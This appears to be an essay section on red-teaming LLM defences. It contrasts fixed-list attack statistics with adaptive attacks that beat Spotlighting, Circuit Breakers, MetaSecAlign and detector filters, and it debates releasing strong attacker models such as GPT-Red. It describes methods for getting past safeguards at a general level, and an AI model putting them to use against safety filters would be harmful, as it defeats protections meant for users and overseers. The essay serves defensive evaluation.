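Some businesses don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, which would normally prevent it from looking for misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, in public testing since November, that looks for such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

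### When the attacker moves second

The 4.4% for Constitutional Classifiers came from a list of prompts that didn't change in response to the defence. Write $S_D(p) = 1$ if prompt $p$ gets past defence $D$, and 0 if it doesn't. A test on a fixed list $L$ measures

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{p \in L} S_D(p)$$

while an attacker who can adapt cares about

$$\max_{p \in R} S_D(p)$$

where $R$ contains every prompt the attacker can find within its budget. The first number can be zero while the second is one. The developer may also have seen $L$, or attacks very like it, before designing $D$.

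*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, shows how much it matters whether the attack is chosen before or after the defence. The researchers attacked 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they used the attack they thought most likely to work from four kinds: calculations with the target's weights, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the prompts, and a competition with more than 500 people. They checked the successes by hand.

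| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any outside text | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
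| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With the benchmark's fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The same defence could therefore seem to stop almost every attack or almost none, depending on who wrote the prompts and when.

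The defences faced different tasks and attacks, so the rows do not rank them. The attackers had as much computing power as they wanted and, against the filters, could see the detector's confidence score. The results prove that these defences can fail but give little indication of how much effort that takes, which is what matters for many products. *The Attacker Moves Second* still recommends detectors as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

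Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences, and most of the detectors that were included were much smaller models. The bounties tested Anthropic's system against people who adapted their attacks, so they are better evidence than the 4.4% figure. People as a group succeeded on every scenario that both they and the evolutionary search tried, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison dates from 2025. GPT-Red and Anvil have since outperformed human testers, so defences now need to be tested against strong automated attackers as well as people.

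### Should strong attackers be public?

Such a test requires access to a strong attacker, and OpenAI has kept GPT-Red to itself. In its announcement, OpenAI says this separation keeps the malicious abilities it trained into the model away from adversaries, while still making its products more robust. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) presents the model as too effective to release. "Hid" is a bit strong, because OpenAI published the model's training method and results.

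The objection is that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the most important tests, so others have to take the company's word for the strength of the attacks that GPT-5.6 resists. A small company that builds an email assistant can't test it with GPT-Red or afford to train an equivalent.

Academic researchers tend to favour publication. In its ethics statement, *The Attacker Moves Second* acknowledges that people could misuse the attack but argues that secrecy would be more dangerous, because developers would go on releasing defences that only appear to work. The researchers told the companies whose models they used in the competition what it was for, and they shortened some successful prompts in the paper. JailbreakBench goes further and archives jailbreak prompts for anyone to test. Among defenders, Sharma and colleagues explain their general method but leave out some details to protect the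 system. The MELON result suggests that this kind of secrecy helps a little but not enough, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it.

Some people would misuse a public attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers state-linked groups, criminals and spyware vendors, and reports that persistent groups test Anthropic's safeguards all the time. It doesn't establish how much a better attacker would help them. Capable open models can already run PAIR or TAP, so withholding the code for a similar attacker probably protects very little.

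Much of the disagreement goes away if the two sides consider prompts, search code and trained weights separately. An attacker can use a single jailbreak prompt immediately, but the target's developer can train against it, so it makes sense to tell the developer first and publish later. Anthropic has a reporting address and paid bounties for this. The code for a search loop helps testers a great deal, but it still needs a capable model that will write the attacks. A trained attacker model already has the skill and doesn't refuse, and nobody can recall its weights after people have copied them. If released, GPT-Red would probably do the most damage to products whose developers had never trained against it. Those developers include the small companies that most need a tool like it.

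OpenAI's choice to withhold the weights therefore seems right, but that isn't a reason to stop others from using the model. Testers could submit a product for it to attack and receive the results without holding the weights. OpenAI has announced wider access for trusted defenders to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model that finds exploitable flaws in software. Anthropic gave the government testers unprotected models and internal documents.

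Such arrangements depend on vetting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors supply human feedback. The setting that disabled them also disabled logging. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-level threat actor.
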